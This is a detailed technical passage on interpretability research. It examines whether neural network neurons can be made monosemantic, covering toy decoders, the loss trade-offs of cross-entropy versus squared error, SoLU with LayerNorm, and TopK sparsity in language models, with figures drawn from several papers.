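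The same bias helps the network on its task. With about eight other features present, their overlaps typically cause interference of about 0.2, so a weak signal is more likely to be interference than a real feature. In the trained decoders, the monosemantic neurons did not activate until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. With features four times rarer, which reduces the interference, this threshold fell to about 0.3.

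Jermyn and colleagues then started training with all the biases near −1, so low that no neuron fired at first. Neurons that do not fire receive no gradient and cannot learn, so the team let the biases decay slowly toward zero until neurons began to fire, and switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting decoders were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their losses were comparable to those of networks trained without this procedure. Penalizing the neurons' activity could produce similar networks, but too strong a penalty raised the loss, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic.

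The re-projector also learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature, even though its target has only 64 numbers and so does not reserve an output for each feature as the decoder task does. On the absolute value task, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but a negative starting bias reliably produced them only when the learning rate was high or the bias decayed slowly. The team thinks this task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range too early.

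### The cost in width

The decoder's loss fell as the team added neurons, until there were more neurons than features. Beyond that point extra neurons hardly improved the loss and mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The team compared networks of equal width with and without the negative starting bias:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Effect of the negative starting bias on loss |
|---|---|
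| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly worse |
| More than 512 | Slightly better |

A narrow layer can have more monosemantic neurons than an ordinary layer of the same width, with little or no increase in loss. But it cannot have a monosemantic neuron for every feature, and its loss is higher than a wide layer's under either training method. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

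Suppressing superposition therefore requires a wider network instead of raising the loss. Each neuron in the decoder has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 256 to 1,024 neurons quadruples the number of weights and the computation. In a standard transformer language model, making every MLP eight times as wide multiplies the number of parameters by about 5.7.

The team tried to reduce the computation needed for wider layers by removing connections at random before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that a dense layer did better for the same amount of computation. This may be partly because the connections were chosen at random. In their weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues instead kept the largest weights after each training step, so that training could influence which connections remained. Even so, they estimate that their models need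 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability.

Even the most monosemantic decoders kept about as many polysemantic neurons as there were input dimensions (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Each of these neurons fires for most features, and together they implement an almost linear function that adds a small amount to every output, between 9 and 16% of the feature's strength. This corrects for the monosemantic neurons, which do not fire on weak signals even though these are occasionally real. The group is about this size because a linear function of 64 inputs needs no more than about 64 neurons. The correction is about this size because projecting 512 features onto 64 dimensions preserves an average of 64/512, or 12.5%, of each.

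The result also requires rare features. Monosemanticity was highest when each feature was present in about one example in 32, so that about 16 were present at once. It declined smoothly as features became more common, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features were present at once, which is too many for any method to recover exactly from a 64-dimensional input. Monosemanticity also dropped when features were very rare, but this seems to be a problem of training time. Each feature appeared so seldom that the biases had mostly decayed before the network learned anything, and slower decay largely fixed this.

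Some features are far more common than others in language. In networks trained on features with a similarly uneven distribution, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had stopped visibly falling, probably because the networks were still learning the rarest features. Two networks with nearly equal losses can therefore differ in how many rare features they have learned.

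### One active neuron at a time

Anthropic's interpretability team, which Jermyn had since joined, tried to do the same for language models. According to Bricken and colleagues, the team expected performance to drop a lot, but thought that even a poor model with monosemantic neurons would be very useful for research. The most extreme attempt, mentioned earlier, allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, since neurons that never fire together cannot form combinations, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

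The paper explains this with a small example. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The network has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it divides the possibilities more evenly and so carries more information about the next token.

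The one-neuron example extends to two neurons, of which at most one fires at a time. The layer then has three states, because silence from both neurons also carries information. If n features are equally common, a state shared by g of them contributes (g/n) ln g to the loss. In a monosemantic code, each neuron fires for one feature and both stay silent for the rest. With four features, two share the silent state and the loss is 0.35. A polysemantic code can have one neuron fire for two features, the other for one, and neither for the fourth. Its loss is also 0.35, because the three states still represent two, one and one features.

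With eight features, the monosemantic code represents six of them by the same state, in which no neuron is active, and its loss is (6/8) ln 6, or 1.34. The best polysemantic code divides the features into groups of three, three and two, and its loss is 1.00. The same calculation gives the following losses for other cases.

| Neurons, at most one active | Features | Best monosemantic code | Best polysemantic code |
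|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.17 |

When features are equally common, the monosemantic code is better if features outnumber neurons by at most one, the two codes tie if the difference is two, and the polysemantic code is better if it is three or more. In a large layer, a difference of three gives the polysemantic code a tiny advantage. With 1,000 neurons, the advantage is 0.0005 nats for 1,003 features, 0.29 nats for 1,100 and 2.8 nats for 2,000.

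These figures overstate a real model's incentive to combine features if the leftover features are rare. In the one-neuron example, suppose A is present half the time and the other three features a sixth of the time each. Firing for A alone then divides the possibilities evenly and gives a loss of 0.55, while firing for both A and B gives 0.61. But real neurons have graded activations, which increase the incentive to combine features. A neuron that fires weakly for A and strongly for B can let the output layer distinguish them, so the network gains information by giving both to the same neuron.

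### Why squared error behaves differently

Jermyn and colleagues trained on squared error, which penalizes uncertainty differently from cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models and in the examples above. If g equally common features share a state, the network gives each of g tokens a probability of 1/g. The cross-entropy is then ln g, and the squared error, summed over the tokens, is 1 − 1/g. When a group grows from three features to six, the cross-entropy rises from 1.10 to 1.79, but the squared error rises only from 0.67 to 0.83. Leaving many features together in one large group therefore adds comparatively little squared error.

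For equally common features, the squared error depends only on how many states the network uses. It is 0.5 for both codes with one neuron and four features, and 0.625 for both with two neurons and eight features. Training on squared error therefore favors neither code in these cases.

Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, proved a more general result for decision trees, which classify examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. He showed how the best single question divides the classes, and a neuron that either fires or doesn't makes the same kind of division. Under the Gini index, which equals the squared error used here, the best question separates the most common class from all the others. Under entropy, which corresponds to cross-entropy, it splits the examples as evenly as possible. If A is present 31% of the time and B, C and D 23% each, the losses are as follows.

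| The neuron fires for | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| A and B | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The same network would thus learn a monosemantic neuron under one loss and a polysemantic neuron under the other.

Breiman also found that entropy often leaves the choice of groups almost arbitrary. In a small simulation with ten classes of random sizes, about 40 divisions put between 49 and 51% of the examples on one side. If many groupings are about equally good, chance differences in training can decide which features share a neuron, and those features may be unrelated.

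Squared error does not guarantee monosemantic neurons, since networks trained on it can still use superposition when they are free to activate several neurons at once. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out when this happens in a toy model with squared error and a quadratic activation. In the best network, the most important features have a dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important aren't stored. How many features share depends on their kurtosis, which is high for rare features. At a kurtosis of 5, a feature isn't worth storing if it is at most half as important as the least important feature with its own dimension. At a kurtosis of 21, that cutoff falls to a tenth. If importance falls off steeply and kurtosis is low, few features are in the range where sharing is worthwhile, so most of the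 stored features don't overlap.

### Does this rule out monosemantic language models?

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models, because language models do not train on squared error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had already reported that informal experiments had persuaded the team that superposition would not have an easy solution, and that they were now trying to extract features from finished dense models. They settled on sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error and so avoid the incentive in the four-feature example.

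The evidence is weaker than the conclusion's wording suggests. The paper gives no losses, layer widths or interpretability scores for the models with one active neuron, so it is unclear how polysemantic they were or whether wider layers would have helped. The four-feature example is sound, but it assumes there are too few neurons. With enough neurons, the monosemantic code has the lowest possible loss under cross-entropy too. Language probably has far more useful features than any practical layer has neurons, so the conclusion may well be right about *fully* monosemantic models, but that would not mean most neurons in a wide, sparse model must be polysemantic.

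In the example, every feature also predicts a different token. If A and B instead predict the same token, a neuron that fires for both gives a loss of 0.35, while one that fires for A and C gives 0.69. Cross-entropy therefore favors combining features with similar predictions, and people may be able to describe such a combination in a few words. A neuron that fires for French and Italian text could count as monosemantic, because it detects Romance languages, or as polysemantic, because its inputs can be split into two languages. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers use several criteria for monosemanticity that don't always give the same answer.

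Studies also use different thresholds for calling a neuron monosemantic. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that many of the specialized neurons in trained MLPs are monosemantic, but it applies that label to neurons that activate predominantly on inputs from one cluster, using a score cutoff of 1/2. Jermyn and colleagues used a much stricter cutoff of 0.999, although the two scores measure somewhat different things.

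Two years after Anthropic changed course, its pessimism was still common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that many models trained to have interpretable activations performed uncompetitively and still had some superposition. Researchers have since returned to the approach with better results. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found a recognizable meaning for each of 20 randomly chosen neurons in a small, very sparse language model. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built sparse features into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but training these models cost an estimated 8 to 14 times as much as training dense ones.

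None of this work has produced a fully monosemantic language model. Gao and colleagues trained the weight-sparse transformers on cross-entropy, then checked neurons and other components from one of the simplest circuits against the whole training distribution. Only some were exactly monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be because a small amount of superposition is always advantageous, or because the models were too narrow, with thousands of hidden dimensions compared with millions in a typical sparse autoencoder.

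## What did the softmax linear unit experiments find in language models?

More than a year before the results with one active neuron, Elhage and colleagues tried a gentler constraint in language models, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Used alone, it made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed as if they were 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step restored performance and kept the apparent gain in interpretability. Researchers still disagree about why this worked. The extra step may have let superposition return in activations too weak to notice, or it may simply have fixed a badly scaled layer.

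### Competition between neurons

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU that is approximately

GeLU(x) = x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate, and it depends only on the neuron's own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, which depends on the inputs of all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

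The gates now add up to 1, so the neurons compete for a fixed total. The paper illustrates the effect with layers of four neurons, for which the formula gives these values:

| Input | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

A feature on a single neuron passes almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the second produces an output only about a quarter as long as the first. If later layers need a strong signal from a feature, this weakening creates an incentive during training to give that feature its own neuron.

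One drawback, visible in the third row, is that two strongly active neurons halve each other's output, even if each has a single meaning and the meanings are unrelated. This suppression is much stronger in a real layer. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a neuron needs an input of about 7.6 to keep half its value when all the others are at zero.

Elhage and colleagues found the 30 to 50% penalty in preliminary experiments, with larger models affected more. They summarize the experiments in one sentence, without a table of losses or model sizes, so the range is hard to check. They say they would expect a penalty if ordinary models benefit from superposition.

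### The added LayerNorm

The team restored the performance by adding an extra LayerNorm between SoLU and the MLP's second matrix. They hoped this would fix the size of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm, which transformers already use elsewhere, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias.

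The experiments compared SoLU models that had an extra LayerNorm with ordinary models across the same range of sizes, up to about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and the largest matched one 1.01 times its size. The researchers think differences this small are probably noise. They did not tune any training settings for SoLU, so it might perform slightly better with tuning. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

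The models also performed similarly on most of the seven benchmarks. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. A network with too little room for rare features might well do worse on TriviaQA, but a single benchmark is weak evidence of that problem.

LayerNorm also cancels part of SoLU. Let Z be the sum of exponentials in the softmax, which is the same for every neuron in the layer. Dividing a vector by Z divides its mean and its standard deviation by Z too, so Z drops out:

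LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

A layer that has been shrunk as a whole therefore returns to full size. The following examples leave out the learned scale and bias.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

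After SoLU, the second vector is about a seventh as long as the first, and the third about a hundredth. After LayerNorm all three have the same length. A feature spread over two neurons can thus reach the next layer at full strength, although it looks negligible to anyone who inspects the activations before LayerNorm. (The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is an exception, because subtracting the mean leaves nothing.)

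LayerNorm cannot undo the suppression of weak neurons by strong ones within the same vector. For the input (4, 1, 1, 0), the first neuron is four times as active as the second before SoLU and about 80 times as active after it. LayerNorm rescales them together, so the second neuron still hardly matters. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU may therefore create two tiers of features, in which those aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

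### What the human evaluators saw

In the blinded ratings, the evaluators judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. A gap that large across four pairs of models is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, or about 20 neurons and 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

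Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator cannot recognize in a minute or two. But the share of interpretable neurons in the ordinary models hardly fell at 64 layers, so this explanation would have to apply mainly to SoLU neurons. They also suggest that something about deep models or their training weakens SoLU's effect.

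The control model scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so LayerNorm alone may make neurons look more interpretable. But its score is based on only 60 neurons, so it is hard to distinguish from either of the others.

The evaluators looked at activations before LayerNorm, which favors SoLU for a reason unrelated to how the network computes. Since LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator Z, a network that used x · exp(x) followed by LayerNorm would make the same predictions. But its activations before LayerNorm would be different, and so might the snippets of text that activated each neuron most strongly, so the evaluators could rate it differently.

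The stricter evaluator marked only about 20% of ordinary neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. The team had the impression that the stricter evaluator was less willing to ignore weak activations. SoLU shrinks weak activations, which may have given this evaluator fewer reasons to reject its neurons.

After further experiments, the team lost confidence in these ratings, for the reasons given earlier, but some of the interpretability gain seems to be real. In a one-layer SoLU model, the team found a neuron that fires on text encoded in base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron's output weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely. They favor fragments of random mixed-case text over common English words,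 which supports the interpretation without relying on the text that activates the neuron most. Larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The team could also easily understand many early neurons in SoLU models, whereas they had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models despite a lot of effort.

### Signs of hidden features

Elhage and colleagues compared text that activated neurons at different strengths before and after the LayerNorm, to look for features that it had brought back. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated passages after the LayerNorm, especially when weakly active.

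One author then examined a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, examples taken after LayerNorm were much more likely not to fit. The check was informal and he knew which group each example came from, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artifact.

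The team concluded that LayerNorm was probably "smuggling" features past SoLU. Someone who studied only the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and wrongly believe they understood the whole layer. The team still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many features they had not understood before.

The check shows that weak activations become less consistent with a neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm, but not how much the model relies on them. LayerNorm could amplify meaningless noise in the same way. To tell the difference, one would have to remove the weak activations and measure the loss.

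Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried this in a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. They took the lowest 10% of activations before LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it, and looked for any that had a surprisingly large effect on the loss, but no distinct group stood out. They also looked for positions in the text where the layer mattered but no single neuron was especially active. LayerNorm amplified these positions no more than random ones.

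The researchers found no compelling evidence of smuggling and left the question open. They warn that they worked quickly and did not check the results carefully. The first test may also have measured the wrong thing, since a feature spread over hundreds of neurons need not have a large effect through any one neuron.

### Did performance return because superposition returned?

Some early readers argued in online discussions that SoLU could not have made a model more interpretable without hurting its performance. They reasoned that training strongly pushes a network to make good use of every neuron. If ordinary networks use more concepts than they have neurons, a network of the same size cannot give every neuron one meaning without losing some concepts. Because the SoLU models' loss matched that of ordinary models, these readers suspected that the concepts were still there in a less visible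 form. One commenter worried more generally that researchers would keep selecting methods that appear to produce interpretable models with no drop in performance, and that these would often be the methods whose tests miss what the models are really doing.

This is a good argument against a fully monosemantic network of the same size, but SoLU only raised the share of neurons that looked interpretable from about 35% to 60%. Some of the original neurons may have been polysemantic without superposition, and Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks became mostly monosemantic with no increase in loss. SoLU could therefore have produced a real but partial gain in interpretability without increasing the loss.

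Elhage and colleagues believe smuggling explains at least part of the recovery. They call the recovery the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues list smuggling as SoLU's main limitation and suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive to compress features. They see this as a reason to try constraints on the whole network, such as sparse weights.

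But LayerNorm might also have helped for the reason the team originally added it. SoLU without LayerNorm would hurt even a network with no superposition. If ten monosemantic neurons are equally active in a wide layer, each keeps at most a tenth of its strength, so a feature's effect depends heavily on how many others are present. With LayerNorm, each has about a third of the strength it would have if it were the only one active. Larger models may have more features active at once, so this could also explain their larger penalty.

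LayerNorm in this position helps ordinary models too. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added one after the GeLU activation in each MLP, along with several other changes to the transformer. The goal was to correct a training imbalance in which early layers received much larger gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) than later ones. In a model with 125 million parameters, removing only this LayerNorm raised perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14.

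That is about 0.016 nats, which by the power law used earlier makes the model perform as if it were about 7% smaller. The benefit is far too small to offset a penalty of 30 to 50%. However, SoLU disturbs the scale of the activations much more than GeLU does, so LayerNorm may have had a larger effect with SoLU.

The result also means that the original comparison may have favored SoLU, because only the SoLU models had the extra LayerNorm. If this layer improves ordinary models by a few percent, they should have it too in a fair comparison, and SoLU might still reduce performance slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the extra LayerNorm as their 16-layer control but reported only its interpretability ratings.

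In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found other signs of a cost that ordinary benchmarks might miss. They joined the early layers of one small language model to the later layers of another, trained only a linear map between the two, and measured the loss. In models with three and four layers, feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model always gave a higher loss than the reverse.

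Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, the SoLU models had not regained everything that ordinary models represent. But the later layers of a GeLU model may be less tolerant of unfamiliar activations. When the team joined two identical models, SoLU again gave better results than GeLU, which suggests that SoLU models are easier to join in general. Brown and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in much larger models.

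Both explanations of the recovery could be partly right. The evidence for smuggling is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the hidden features account for most of the restored performance. One test would be to train a SoLU model that keeps LayerNorm but sets weak activations to zero before it, for example by keeping only the 100 most active neurons. LayerNorm could still correct the scale and help with training, but features that depend on many weak activations would be lost. If the model again performed as if it were 30 to 50% smaller, the hidden features would explain most of the recovery. If it stayed close to the ordinary model, the improvement in scale and training would be the better explanation.

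Removing weak activations might hurt any model, so the experiment would also need a GeLU model with the same LayerNorm and cutoff. A simpler test would replace LayerNorm with a learned scale for each neuron that stays the same for every input, and tune the learning rate separately. Such a scale can't selectively amplify the inputs that SoLU suppresses, so a full recovery of performance would be strong evidence against smuggling. A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because a fixed scale also can't correct for how many neurons are active.

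## What does keeping only a few neurons active cost a language model?

Features may have stayed in superposition under SoLU because a later normalization amplified small activations. A TopK rule prevents this by setting every neuron outside the K largest to exactly zero. How much the rule harms performance depends heavily on where researchers apply it. When one team applied it to everything that passes between layers, the loss rose by 0.09 to 0.24 nats, and the models lost most of their skill on some benchmarks. When another team applied it only to MLP neurons, a five-layer model matched the loss of a dense one but needed eight times as many neurons. Larger models with sparse MLPs lose little accuracy, but their developers built them for speed and did not test whether each neuron has a single meaning.

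### TopK on the hidden states

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) added a TopK step to most layers of a standard transformer. The step keeps the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in the layer's output vector (its hidden state) and sets the rest to zero. This vector is the residual stream, whose coordinates normally have no special meaning. TopK makes features more likely to line up with individual coordinates, so the team treats each coordinate as a neuron.

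The team softened the constraint by keeping the last two layers dense and phasing in TopK over the first 20% of training, during which the values outside the top 64 shrink gradually to zero. It trained dense and sparse models at six sizes, each on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The last column below is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two models' perplexities on held-out text.

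| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | TopK perplexity | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The gap between the dense and sparse models grows with depth and hardly changes with width. Going from 8 to 24 layers at width 2,048 lowers the dense model's loss by 0.18 nats but the sparse model's by only 0.06. At both widths, the 24-layer sparse model does worse than the 8-layer dense model. The power law used earlier gives a similar result, with the largest sparse model performing as if it were about 71% smaller.

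The gap may accumulate with each sparse layer rather than depend on depth itself. The last two layers are always dense, so the three depths have 6, 14 and 22 sparse layers. At width 2,048, the gap is between 0.010 and 0.016 nats per sparse layer. Adding dense layers to a model while keeping the number of sparse layers fixed could separate the two explanations.

The dense models also show how much extra width would make up for the constraint. Interpolation between the two widths indicates that a sparse model matches a dense model of width 1,024 when it is about 1.3 times as wide at 8 layers, 1.6 times at 16 and 1.9 times at 24. Doubling the width means roughly two to four times as many parameters, depending on whether the MLPs also get more neurons.

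### The effect on benchmarks

Takahashi and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance", or their claim that the largest model's accuracies are within a few points of the dense model's.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Dense | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 25% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
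| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | about 25% | 29.5% | 21.4% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | near 0% | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| WinoGrande (resolving a pronoun) | 50% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 25.4% | 27.8% |

On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the sparse model lost about four fifths of the dense model's advantage over guessing. The scores on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA look stable mainly because the dense model was barely better than guessing on them.

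The sparse models do worse on ARC-Easy than their perplexities would lead one to expect. The smallest dense model, with a perplexity of 14.67, answers 50% of the questions correctly, while the largest sparse model, with a better perplexity of 11.63, answers only 33%. Sparsity also nearly doubles the largest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 11.7 to 22.0, and more than triples the smallest model's. The gap on this text mostly shrinks with depth, whereas on held-out training data it grows. The sparse models may have lost skills that have little effect on the average loss on their training text, or some detail of the tests, such as short prompts, may lower their performance.

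### Which part of the constraint is expensive?

In the smallest model, the cost depends little on how many neurons are active. Takahashi and colleagues varied this number (K) from 8 to 512 in a model with eight layers and a width of 1,024.

| K | Perplexity | Gap to the dense model in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 17.32 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 15.91 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 15.81 | 0.07 |

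(The accuracies for these models are unreliable, since the entries for K = 8 and K = 64 are identical on all six benchmarks.)

With half of all coordinates active, about four fifths of the gap at K = 64 remains. One likely reason is that TopK keeps the largest values rather than the largest absolute values. If a hidden state has about as many negative values as positive ones, keeping the largest half discards nearly all the negative ones, which an ordinary residual stream would carry unchanged from layer to layer. Much of the gap at this size may therefore come from applying a nonlinearity to the stream, and keeping the largest absolute values might avoid some of it.

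The last layers are especially sensitive to sparsity. The gap is 0.28 nats when all eight layers are sparse, 0.15 when the last layer is dense, and 0.09 when the last two are dense. A model with a sparse final layer has to rank 32,000 possible next tokens from only 64 nonzero numbers.

At K = 64, widening the eight-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered perplexity from 16.13 to 10.16, but widening it further to 8,192 raised perplexity slightly, to 10.28. The team used the same training recipe for every width, so the widest model may only have needed different settings.

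In return for these losses, individual neurons became more selective. In the first layers, the entropy of a neuron's activation over the vocabulary, which measures how widely the activation spreads, was about 9.4 in the dense model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse one. If these figures are in nats, a typical neuron's activation was spread as if evenly over about 12,000 tokens in the dense model and 400 to 1,100 in the sparse one. This is a crude test of monosemanticity, because a neuron for one broad topic scores badly by responding to many tokens, while a neuron for two unrelated words scores well. A second measure, based on how similar in meaning a neuron's preferred tokens are, also improved.

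The team also raised the activation of single neurons to see what they do. Raising one that responds to "work" made the model write about engines and power plants. The same coordinate responded to that word in nearly every layer. The generated text was often repetitive, and raising a neuron for numbers produced little more than a string of number words.

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) had earlier added a similar bottleneck to models that were already trained. It replaced the output of each attention head or MLP with a sum of k vectors, called codes, chosen from a learned list, then fine-tuned the model to work with them. Each code is either on or off, so unlike a TopK neuron it cannot represent how strongly a feature is present.

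A language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, had a loss of 2.41 nats. With eight codes per attention head, its loss rose to 2.74, slightly worse than the 2.72 of an ordinary 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the same text. With 64 codes per head, it was 2.55. The MLPs were harder to compress. Using 100 codes for each MLP gave a loss of 3.03, though using 16 groups of 64 codes reduced it to 2.57.

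A layer can have more codes than dimensions, so codes make features easier to find without requiring a neuron for each. In a small network trained on sequences from a machine with 100 states, codes identified the current state with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best neurons at the same recall. The team found codes for several hundred combinations of a state and a digit, although each MLP layer had only 128 neurons.

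### TopK inside the MLP

Korznikov and colleagues applied TopK only to the MLP neurons, after the ReLU, and left the residual stream dense. Their models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP has 256 × M neurons, where M is a width multiplier. The team trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). They trained every model on the same 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

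The final losses roughly follow

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

According to this fit, doubling the number of neurons lowers the loss by 2.6%, and allowing eight times as many active neurons lowers it by 3.1%. Korznikov and colleagues use it to estimate how much width makes up for greater sparsity. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032. To cancel this, the width must grow by a factor m for which m^0.038 is also 1.032:

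m = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.9 to 3.0 when the two exponents are set at opposite ends of their confidence intervals. For the model the team studied most closely, with M = 32 and K = 8, the fit predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss is 1.466. This error is more than half the predicted effect of going from K = 64 to K = 8. Each combination also had only one training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

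The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models, and the factor relative to a dense model is larger. The sparse model with M = 32 and K = 8 needs 8,192 neurons per layer to reach about the same loss as the dense model with M = 4, which needs 1,024. This factor of eight is also approximate, because the team tried only powers of two.

The fit gives a similar result if one treats a dense model as having K equal to its number of neurons. It then predicts that a dense model with M of about 4.5 would match the sparse one. It also predicts a loss of about 1.30 for a dense model with all 8,192 neurons and 1.44 for the sparse model, so the constraint would raise the loss by about 0.14 nats at equal size.

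Excluding embeddings, the sparse model has about 5.7 times as many parameters as the dense model with the same loss. The increase in computation is smaller because the second matrix only has to process the eight active neurons. But the network must still compute the input to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest, so even software that skipped every zero would need about four times as many multiplications per MLP as the dense model. Korznikov and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts models as evidence that extra width can add little computation.

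Width also has a practical limit. At M = 64 and K = 8, 23% of the neurons were dead (they almost never fired), even though the team regularly restarted inactive neurons during training. At M = 32, only 3.5% were dead, so the team chose that model.

### How much interpretability the extra width buys

Korznikov and colleagues ran a version of the detection test described earlier on 100 random neurons from each of four models. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini had to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing scores 0.5.

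| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. It scores 0.366 above random guessing, about three and a half times the dense model's margin of 0.105. Width alone explains only a small part of the difference, since the dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scores 0.667.

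The test may exaggerate the difference. A neuron in the sparse model is active on about one token in 1,000 on average. A dense neuron can be weakly active on a large share of tokens, which makes it harder to describe what separates its active examples from its inactive ones. The active examples are also more likely to come from strong activations, where neurons tend to be easiest to interpret. Still, the gap is very large, and the 20 neurons the team inspected by hand support the same conclusion. For example, one fires at the moral of a story and another on loud noises.

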